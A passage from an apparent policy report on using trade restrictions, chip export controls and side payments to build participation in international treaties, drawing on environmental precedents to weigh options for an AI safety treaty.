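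Fishing is a harder test because ships can change nationality. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. In the 1990s, ships registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were not members, caught bluefin tuna outside those limits. In 1996, the commission told its members to ban imports of bluefin from all three countries. Japan, the main buyer of bluefin, was a member, so the ban closed the most valuable market. Panama joined in 1998, Honduras in 2001 and Belize in 2005.

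The commission also used an import ban against one of its own members, Equatorial Guinea, in 1999. But some shipowners responded to the bans by moving their vessels to other countries' flags, and the commission later extended bans to countries such as Cambodia and Bolivia. A state that earns little from registering ships can easily give up the business, so these cases are weak evidence of how a major power would respond.

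For many years, wider membership did not protect the fish either. The commission's scientists estimated that boats in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean caught about 61,000 tonnes of bluefin in 2007, roughly twice the legal quota. Members' own fleets caught much of the excess. The import bans had raised the cost of staying out, but the treaty still lacked strict limits and reliable enforcement for members.

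### What does trade law allow?

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates wildlife trade, so its members can punish a state by cutting off that trade. Members need permits to trade in protected animals and plants, and they may trade with outsiders only if those countries provide comparable documents. A committee of members can also recommend that all members suspend wildlife trade with a particular country.

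Thailand faced such a suspension in April 1991 and got it lifted a year later, after passing a stronger wildlife law. The United Arab Emirates left the convention in 1988, while members were suspending wildlife trade with it, but rejoined in 1990. Singapore, a center of the wildlife trade, joined in November 1986, two months after the United States banned wildlife imports from it.

Thailand was already a member, so its case is evidence about compliance. Singapore's case shows more directly that a trade ban can bring in an outsider, although the pressure came from one large importer rather than a joint decision under the convention. Each country stood to lose a fairly small trade and could regain it by passing a law or joining, without giving up a major industry or a military advantage.

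World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from discriminating between one another's goods, but include exceptions for conserving natural resources. In the 1990s, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998, the WTO's appeals judges accepted that protecting turtles could justify a trade restriction, but ruled that the United States had applied its ban unfairly. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had demanded that all of them adopt nearly the same rules.

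The United States then allowed other ways of protecting turtles and pursued negotiations with the Asian countries. In 2001, the judges upheld the revised policy, ruling that the United States had to make a serious, good-faith effort to reach an agreement but could use the ban before reaching one. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the WTO's position on such links as ambiguous, but read past rulings as more favorable to multilateral measures than to unilateral ones.

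Legal approval for trade penalties matters less than it did in 2001. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses at the first stage can often block the ruling by appealing. But a state that considers a penalty illegitimate can still retaliate, even if judges would have upheld the penalty.

### Is Europe's carbon charge bringing others in?

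The European Union now applies a milder trade measure without a treaty. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU began phasing it in during 2023, and importers have incurred charges since the start of 2026. They can deduct any carbon price the producer already paid at home. A foreign government can therefore introduce its own carbon price and keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

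The EU designed the charge to stop production from moving to countries with weaker climate policies, not to make those countries join an agreement. Nordhaus had expected charges of this kind to do little to increase participation because they apply only to emissions from making traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so taxing those exports would put almost no pressure on its coal plants.

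The direct cost of the EU's carbon border charge to other countries is small. *The EU's CBAM* (Dolphin and Ferrucci, 2026) estimates that this cost is at most 1.2 percent of a country's exports to the EU, though it could be much higher for particular steel and aluminum products. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) finds that the charge would reduce national spending outside the EU by about 0.02 percent and slightly increase it inside, so the side that imposes the charge does not lose by it, as with Nordhaus's tariff.

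The number of carbon taxes and permit markets outside the EU nevertheless rose from 32 to 57 between the first announcement of the charge in 2019 and August 2025, according to *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026). The charge may not have caused this increase, because governments may have acted for domestic reasons or in response to the Paris climate agreement.

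*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026) studied 163 countries from 2014 to 2025 and found that those whose exports were more exposed to the charge became more likely to announce carbon pricing after 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2 percent. The response began years before anyone had to pay the charge and came mostly from high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

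This is better evidence than the rising total, but exposure may also reflect other ties to the EU. Countries that sell the EU a lot of steel are often its neighbors, and some hope to become members, which gives them a separate reason to copy its laws. A government could also announce a carbon price and then set it so low that its industry barely changes.

The rules for deducting foreign carbon prices affect how much the charge can restrain emissions abroad. Fischer and Mehling note that the EU commonly buys only 1 to 6 percent of what foreign producers make. If those producers could avoid the charge by buying cheap carbon credits for their exports alone, their governments would have little reason to put a carbon price on the rest of their output. Draft rules from May 2026 would count only payments under binding domestic schemes and limit the use of international credits to 10 percent of the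 emissions covered by such a scheme.

A model by Timothé Beaufils, Joschka Wanner and Leonie Wenz estimates which countries would find it worthwhile to adopt carbon pricing in response to the EU's carbon price on imports. *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the results for a carbon price of $100 a ton. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would join the EU, raising the cut in world emissions from 399 million to 691 million tonnes a year.

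In Nordhaus's model, China would join only if the carbon price were below $20. Yet Fischer and Mehling list the extension of China's carbon market to industry among recent changes that could bring a further 12.5 percent of world emissions under carbon pricing. Both findings can be right, because China can expand its own market without accepting a price near $100. As in the model, moderate trade pressure may persuade a large economy to take a modest step but not an expensive one.

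Poorer countries have barely responded. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that many lack the money and administrative capacity to run a carbon-pricing system, and argues that they will need technical help. These countries can be left with no practical way to avoid the charge on what they sell to Europe.

Many governments also object that the EU imposed the charge unilaterally. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) describes repeated protests from India and South Africa and renewed tension at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Russia opened a WTO dispute over the charge in May 2025.

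Moreschi and Medinilla's *CBAM turns inward* says EU institutions are due to negotiate an extension of the EU's carbon border charge by the end of 2026. In the Potsdam model, covering more sectors could make joining worthwhile for more countries, including the United States. But the Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does* warns that extending the charge to finished goods could shift its purpose toward protecting European industry. Trading partners that saw it as protectionism would have more reason to retaliate, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's model retaliation makes joining less attractive.

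## Could access to chips and markets be the trade restriction for AI?

An AI treaty could use Montreal's method if its members controlled something that outsiders needed and could not make. Advanced AI chips come closest. Members could also withhold chipmaking machines, cloud computing power, access to AI models, and the right to sell in their markets.

A few companies control the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the fast memory that AI chips also need.

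| What members could withhold | Who controls it now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Nvidia and TSMC, under US and Taiwanese rules | Buyers can smuggle or resell them |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML for the most advanced kind | A machine keeps making chips for years after delivery |
| Cloud computing | Owners of data centers, under their governments' rules | A customer can hide behind a subsidiary |
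| AI models | Developers, unless they publish the weights | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Sales in members' markets | Each government, for its own market | A product may not reveal which AI its makers used |

No government controls the whole chip supply chain. US export rules already impose obligations on foreign chip factories, but a treaty that relied on denying access to chips would need Taiwan's cooperation, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

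### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan for using both chips and markets. Governments would first agree on minimum safety standards and write them into national law. In one version, national regulators would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips. A licensed data center could not supply computing power to an unlicensed developer.

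A new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries.

An optional last step would require a country to put these trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Under most treaties, punishing an offender also hurts the punisher, so each state waits for another to act. Here, a state that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its certificate and face the bans itself. Trager and colleagues acknowledge the danger that the tipping point could also work in reverse. If a few large markets left, the others might follow.

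Small countries would have to do little under the plan, because the organization could monitor companies for governments that lack their own regulator. This would address a problem poorer countries have had with Europe's carbon charge. Countries with leading laboratories would oversee those laboratories themselves, to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors. China would therefore have to accept an American regulator's findings about American laboratories, checked only by an outside audit of that regulator.

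Aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of countries that don't. China accepts foreign flight crews' licenses only if they meet the same standards. Both rivals make access depend on a shared rule, but neither loses military strength when the other's airliners are safe. Trager and colleagues concede that the major powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear materials.

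The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its armed forces built a model of any size. Military AI is the part of the race that rivals fear most.

The import ban faces the same problem that circuit boards posed under the Montreal Protocol. Members could block an AI service sold directly from an uncertified country. But the plan would also cover any AI that helped develop a product, and inspectors could not tell from a car which model helped an engineer write its software. Trager and colleagues point to systems that trace timber from forest to shop and to new standards for recording where digital files come from. Such records work only if suppliers keep them honestly. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Washington is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use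 of Chinese AI models. Those disclosures would supply some of the information an import ban needs.

Trager and colleagues argue for trade penalties by citing Hoffman's finding that treaties about trade and finance tend to work. Hoffman's review did not test whether a safety treaty works better with a trade ban attached, although its results on enforcement give the idea some support.

### Chips for members only

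Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would build on existing US export controls, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also carry out frontier training runs in a joint project. China could therefore earn the right to buy chips by regulating its developers, but it would be excluded from the project most likely to stay ahead of those developers.

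The draft by Scher and colleagues would treat outsiders more severely. Only members could operate chips or chip factories that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Members would normally get permission to buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders would normally be refused. Members would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or finer, including smartphone processors. If these limits were not enough, members could stop outsiders from renting chips in their data centers or using their AI models online. Economic sanctions could follow, and the draft would also let members disrupt a dangerous project by other means, so an outsider would risk more than losing trade.

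The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter than those for chips because a factory can produce chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. A country might join, build factories and then leave. Even a sale between members would therefore need the consent of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Each would have a veto, so Washington could block China's purchase of ASML's machines even after China signed the treaty. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 states that decided most questions by majority.

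None of these penalties would bring in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues assume that the two countries would found the coalition out of fear of superintelligence, then use access to chips to bring in other states. Those states matter because, without them, the next-closest developer might catch up within only a couple of years of a joint US-Chinese halt.

The threat looks strong against most of those states. A country with no leading AI laboratory gives up little by accepting a limit on training, and if both powers were members, it would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips. South Korea similarly faced losing its export markets under the Montreal Protocol. But if China stayed out and sold its own chips abroad, other outsiders would have a supplier. The Protocol's members faced the same danger when India and China might have formed a separate market for CFCs.

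### When the goods are already under embargo

Trade penalties are harder to make work between the two rivals themselves. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, when there are only two states, a penalty works only if the trade a state would lose by staying out is worth more than what it would gain by free riding.

Suppose a state loses 5 by restraining itself, and its restraint brings 3 to each side, so it gains 2 by free riding. Free trade between the two states is worth 3 to each. The table shows what a state gets if its rival has already joined.

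| Trade before the treaty | Treaty's terms | Joining | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open, worth 3 | Outsider loses all of it | 9 | 8 |
| Goods worth 2 already under embargo | Outsider loses the remaining 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Goods worth 2 already under embargo | Members get them back; outsider loses the remaining 1 | 9 | 8 |

In the second row, the state is already under embargo and goes without those goods whether it joins or not, so they cannot affect its decision. They become an incentive again only if the treaty offers to restore them to members. Even in the first and third rows, each state would join only if it expected the other to join.

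The model also assumes that both sides gain from trade, which may be false for chips traded between military rivals. Suppose the restored goods are chips, worth 2 to China, and the United States counts China's access to them as a loss of 2 to itself. The United States would then get 5 by joining and 8 by staying out. It would therefore reject the offer that persuaded China to join, unless supervision of the chips made them much less threatening.

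The gain from free riding depends on what the treaty demands and what each government believes about AI. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest between the two countries would not stop developing it, however much trade it lost. It would give up far less by reporting incidents or allowing outside testing, so a moderate trade penalty might be enough to make it comply.

### What is left to threaten?

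The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, although it relaxed the controls for a time. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. From January 15, 2026, officials judged applications for chips like the H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions included enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against remote use by others.

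Nvidia no longer ships licensed Hopper products to China, though it sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The US government has also been closing indirect routes to advanced chips. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs US export controls, told exporters that they need a license to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in other countries. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance responded to concerns that Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia.

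A broader rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for chips bound for overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to clear designs from companies Washington has not approved.

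The rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip supply. This resembles the proposal by Trager and colleagues, since a government would use both its chips and its market to make third countries enforce a ban. But Washington's ban targets China and involves no safety standard. The restriction depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer could not escape it by accepting a compute limit. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, let a country outside the treaty keep trading if it made the same cuts as members.

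*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the US controls as an existing de facto constraint on computing power between the two countries. These controls put China in the second row of the table.

China also has leverage, chiefly through rare earths, minerals that key American industries need. AsiaOne reported on November 21 that shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. This means Beijing has also carried out part of its threat already. It has promised to retaliate against the chip curbs, and a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official said Beijing now keeps its promises "step by step" to avoid giving everything up at once.

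Both governments also want to use their leverage for other purposes. Washington wants farm purchases, rare earths and the release of two detained Americans, and Beijing wants concessions on Taiwan. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. The countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, unless they extend it.

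The largest unused threat is probably the loss of ordinary trade. A US senator has introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, which would end its favorable tariff treatment. If Congress passed it for reasons unrelated to an AI treaty, revocation could no longer be used as a threat in that treaty, though restoring the status could be used as an incentive.

### How long will chips give leverage?

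Chips give leverage only while outsiders cannot replace them or manage with fewer. China is still severely short of chips. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of the gap between the countries, but the choice of sites is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

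Chinese developers are nevertheless finding uses for Huawei's chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does, so this is weak evidence that Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's for training. But a company that uses Ascend chips to answer users can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training.

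Substitutes for Nvidia's chips make it cheaper to stay outside an AI treaty, whereas substitutes for CFCs made it cheaper to join the Montreal Protocol, because members had to stop using the gases.

A laggard without the leader's chips can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Treaty members could cut outsiders off from their models, but they would lose paying customers and would still have to catch buyers who used false names.

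Better algorithms weaken the leverage further. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

That is within reach of a fairly small data center. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running efficiently, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, and the largest data centers have more than ten times that many chips. An outsider would still need algorithms as good as Anthropic's, but it could assemble that much computing power from smuggled chips or a larger number of weaker ones.

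Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute required to reach a given capability drops threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴, the limit in their draft, in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, which would shorten the time to roughly two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

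These figures describe how soon an outsider could match today's models, and by then the leaders will have better ones. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers use it to test new ideas as well as to train the final model. Denying a rival chips could therefore keep it behind for longer than the size of one training run suggests. It would be much less reliable for keeping a rival below a fixed level of danger, which is what a safety treaty needs.

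### Trade the controls away or keep them?

If the controls will give Washington less leverage each year, it has reason to bargain with them soon. China can do nothing at present to get the controls lifted, so they give it no reason to accept a safety limit. Offering to relax them in return for a verified limit would move China from the second row of the table to the third. It would also help ease Beijing's suspicion that safety talks are a way of containing China. Keeping Nvidia out of the Chinese market leaves its customers there to Huawei, which helps build the Chinese chip industry that would end this leverage.

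The American government sees the controls mainly as protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits, and does not mention negotiations. Bessent regards the American lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Aschenbrenner hoped that such a lead would allow time for safety work. Epoch's estimate suggests that the United States still has an advantage in computing power to protect. A concession would also be hard to reverse, because delivered chips keep working after the buyer breaks its promise.

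In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is greatest when one state has a modest lead. Selling China enough chips to reduce a large American lead to a modest one could therefore make a mutual pause less stable, even if full equality would make it more stable. Tightening chip controls on a nearly equal rival could also make a pause less stable, by creating a modest lead.

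Washington could limit the risk by releasing chips in small batches. Chips become outdated within a few years, so China would have to keep complying to get replacements, whereas chipmaking machines would end that dependence. Scher and colleagues also envisage chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if inspectors could no longer verify their use. But the council acts by consensus, so China could veto an order to disable its own chips. The technology is also not ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop. Threefold annual progress would cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time.

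## When do side payments and treaty funds work?

Side payments give states a reason to join a treaty without penalizing those that stay out, as trade restrictions do. They helped bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol after its trade bans had failed to do so. But the states that fund the payments may be tempted to leave to avoid paying.

In the five-state example, a treaty of three gives each member 6 and each outsider 11. A treaty of four would give each member 8, so to persuade a fourth state to join, the three members would have to pay it 3, or 1 each, to make up the difference. Each of the three would then have 7 after the payment, which is more than the 6 it had before.

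No state is worse off under this bargain, but it isn't stable. If one of the payers left, the other three members, including the newcomer, would still do better to keep the treaty than to give up restraint. The payer that left would get 6 from their restraint and 5 from abandoning its own, for a total of 11 instead of 7.

| Treaty | Each original member gets | Each paid state gets | Each unpaid outsider gets | An original member that left would get |
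|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, no payments | 6 | – | 11 | 5 |
| Three members pay a fourth | 7 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| Three members pay a fourth and a fifth | 8 | 13 | – | 13 |

No other way of dividing the money would help. Four members have 32 between them, but each can get 11 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 44. Five members have 50 and would need 65. Payments only move money between members, and when the states are identical, there is not enough of it to make every member better off staying than free riding.

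In their early work on pollution treaties, Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a treaty, even to include every state, if some members are committed to staying in it. In the last row of the table, three committed states bring in both of the others and still end up with 8 each instead of 6. But each committed state could get 13 by leaving, so something other than self-interest has to keep it in. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, therefore call such a treaty only partially self-enforcing.

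In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) objects that the result follows almost trivially from the assumption of commitment, which contradicts the idea of a self-enforcing treaty. This is fair as a point about theory, but some governments do behave as if they were committed because their voters or laws demand it. The European Union, for example, kept its Kyoto limit after the United States refused to ratify. The theory implies that negotiators should look for such states before they design a system of payments.

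The prospect of payment can also discourage states from committing to restraint on their own, as Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider found in a 1997 model. If this effect is strong enough, total emissions in the model end up higher than they would have been without payments. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, reply that the result depends critically on how Hoel and Schneider modeled the social pressure to join.

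### What if one state has much more to lose?

Payments work better when some states suffer far more from the problem than others. Suppose restraint still costs each state 5, but one state gets 10 for every state that restrains itself, and the other four get only 1 each. Without payment, the four would not restrain themselves even as a group, because each would gain 4 from their joint restraint at a cost of 5. The fifth state would restrain itself anyway.

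That state can pay each of the others 4 to join it. It then gets 50 from the restraint of all five and pays out 16, which leaves it with 34, compared with 10 if it acted alone. If it left the treaty, the others would go back to doing nothing, so it has no reason to leave. Each paid state gets 9, the same as it would get by leaving while the others stayed, so a payment slightly above 4 gives it a reason to stay.

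Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge proved a more general version of this, in which countries choose how much to emit. If the countries are identical, a treaty in their model never has more than three members. If they differ in the damage they suffer, one or two badly affected countries can pay others to join, and the treaty grows with the size of that difference.

They credit Scott Barrett with explaining why a large difference in how much states suffer matters. States that suffer little will clearly stay out of any treaty that does not pay them, so the state that suffers most cannot leave the work to them. In the first example, by contrast, a payer could leave because the others would continue without it.

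Differences in the cost of cutting emissions help much less. A country with high costs can pay one with low costs to cut in its place. But as more countries join the treaty, the low-cost countries have more to gain by leaving, and the high-cost countries' ability to pay does not keep up.

### Paying with sealskins

The North Pacific fur seal treaty of 1911 is the classic case of states paying each other for restraint. The seals breed on a few islands, mainly the Pribilofs, which the United States acquired with Alaska. Hunters on land could pick out young males and leave the females, but hunters at sea shot whatever they found, including pregnant females and mothers with pups on shore. Many wounded seals escaped or sank. *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, a history by the US ocean agency NOAA, cites an 1872 survey estimate of about four million seals in the Pribilof herd. By 1912, about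 216,000 were left.

The United States tried to close the eastern Bering Sea to foreign sealers. *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* recounts how an international tribunal rejected the American claim and wrote its own rules to protect the seals, after which sealing at sea increased. The United States, Russia and Japan signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* in 1897. Because Canada's sealers were British subjects, the convention could take effect only if Britain joined, and Britain refused.

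Fourteen years later, Britain accepted a treaty that compensated it. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911) banned all four states from sealing at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, the United States promised Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the skins it took on its islands every year. Russia promised them the same shares of its own harvest. Japan, which had a smaller herd on Robben Island, promised 10 percent each to the United States, Canada and Russia.

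The negotiators also dealt with the risk that an owner would kill few seals and so deliver few skins. The United States guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 skins each in any year with a commercial harvest. Together they would therefore get 2,000 skins from a harvest of 3,000, instead of 900. If the United States stopped the harvest, it owed each of them $10,000 a year, unless the herd had fallen below 100,000. In 1912 Congress banned sealing on the islands for five years, so this rule soon became relevant.

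The United States also advanced Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, and would recover the money by keeping some of the skins it later owed them. The advance gave the two governments money while the herd was still small, and the later deliveries of skins gave them a reason to let it grow.

The owners could afford the payments because ending the hunt at sea made the herd more valuable. The United States could give away 30 percent of a growing harvest and still gain. If Japan had sent its ships back to sea, the owners could have withheld its share of the skins. Each of the four states also knew that the treaty might collapse if it left, as Britain's refusal had shown in 1897.

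The sealing treaty relied on enforcement as well as payments. Members refused imports of sealskins without an official certificate, and their navies could seize each other's sealing ships. Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, gives five reasons for the treaty's success: the redistribution of the catch, the ban itself, enforcement of participation, enforcement of compliance, and measures to keep new hunters out. We can't tell from one treaty how much each contributed.

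The fur seal herd recovered from about 200,000 to about 1.5 million in some 40 years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *1961 Alaska Fur Seal Investigations* (1961). The treaty ended in October 1941, when Japan withdrew. Russia and Japan had been at war only six years before they signed it. Rivals can therefore share a harvest, at least when neither can use it against the other.

### What did Russia's surplus allowances buy?

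The Kyoto Protocol paid Russia in emission allowances by setting its limit far above its actual emissions. Russia could sell the unused allowances, which negotiators called "hot air", to any country over its own limit.

Suppose a treaty allows Russia to emit 100 units, but Russia emits only 71 without making any cuts and sells the right to emit the other 29 to Japan. Japan can then exceed its own limit by 29 units. Both countries comply with the treaty, but neither has made a cut to offset those 29 units. Barrett warns that if countries comply by buying this kind of surplus, known as "hot air", global emissions may be no lower than they would be without a treaty.

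Russia's membership was valuable to the other members because, once the United States had refused to ratify Kyoto, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The emission allowances Russia could sell may not have been the main reason it ratified in 2004, since they had become less valuable when the United States, the most likely large buyer, stayed out. In May 2004 the European Union also agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin publicly linked WTO entry to Kyoto.

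Kyoto also let rich countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave them credits toward their own limits. Much of the early money went to factories that made a refrigerant gas and released HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Barrett cites Michael Wara's estimate that rich countries could have paid to eliminate these emissions for less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits. The factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, so they had an incentive to make more refrigerant in order to be paid for destroying the by-product.

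Russia's allowances and the HFC-23 credits were both badly priced. Buyers of the allowances got Russia's membership but no emissions cuts, and buyers of the credits paid many times what the cuts cost to make.

### Could students agree on a price?

*Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can find a suitable price when a bargain is available. It studied geoengineering, in particular cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. One country may be able to afford this alone. The country that wants the most cooling could then set the temperature for everyone, and the others might pay it to do less.

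The researchers recruited 264 students at the University of Bologna and put them in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions did not mention climate. In every round, a team received 150 tokens. It paid 4 tokens for each unit it produced and lost 10 for each unit of difference between the group's total and the team's own ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units.

Suppose one team wants 2 units and another wants 10. Without payments, the second team produces 10 units and earns 110 tokens, while the first earns 70. If the second team produced only 2, it would earn 62 and the first would earn 150. The second team would lose 48 tokens and the first would gain 80, so both are better off if the first pays the second anything between 48 and 80 tokens to produce 2.

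Some sessions allowed open offers, in which any team could promise any other up to 150 tokens for producing a certain amount. The computer made the transfer if the other team complied. Other sessions had structured offers, which only the teams with lower ideals could make. These teams had to choose a payment of 34 or 70 tokens and a target of 2 or 6 units. In groups of six, the two teams with the highest ideal had to meet the target together, and they split all the payments equally.

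| | No payments | Open offers | Structured offers | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: average units | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Pairs: total earnings per round | 203 | 198 | 216 | 233 |
| Pairs: rounds with a payment | – | 29% | 48% | – |
| Groups of six: average units | 9.8 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Groups of six: total earnings per round | 586 | 605 | 633 | 716 |
| Groups of six: rounds with a payment | – | 68% | 28% | – |

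In theory, payments could have produced the best outcome for the group every time. Open offers made no statistically significant difference, even in pairs. Structured offers reduced overproduction in both pairs and groups of six. In groups of six, they raised earnings by 8 percent, about a third of the possible gain. The smaller rise in earnings in pairs could have been due to chance.

The students made plenty of offers, but many were too low. In open bargaining, only 28 percent of the offers to the team with the higher ideal would have left that team better off, compared with 79 percent in structured bargaining. Teams also accepted only 58 percent of profitable offers in open bargaining, compared with 82 percent in structured bargaining.

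In groups of six, open bargaining produced many payments, but they had little effect unless both teams with the highest ideal cut back, because either could produce what the other had given up. When a group made at least two offers to these teams, all of the offers went to the same team 36 percent of the time. Under the structured rules, every offer went to both teams, so fewer payments had a larger effect.

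Ghidoni and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the shorter list of possible offers. The structured rules beat open offers by about the same margin in pairs, which had no negotiating blocs, and in groups of six. Chat records and a quiz suggested that few teams had misunderstood the game.

These results probably understate what diplomats could achieve, because the teams could communicate only through their offers. Participants in earlier experiments who could talk freely usually reached efficient bargains. But the students also had an advantage governments lack, since the computer enforced every promise to pay. The experiment therefore tested whether they could find a deal, but not whether they would honor it.

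### How does the Multilateral Fund work?

A treaty fund can settle in advance who pays, what for and how much. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has done this since 1991. Developed countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which divides the UN's budget among its members mainly by national income, so they don't have to renegotiate each country's share from scratch every time, and everyone can see who has not paid.

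The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of meeting the treaty's limits. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $500,000 replacing old machines anyway, the fund would pay $1.5 million, less any savings from the new process. The fund also refused to pay for converting CFC-using capacity installed after July 1995, so companies could not build new factories just to be paid to change them, which was a risk with the HFC-23 credits.

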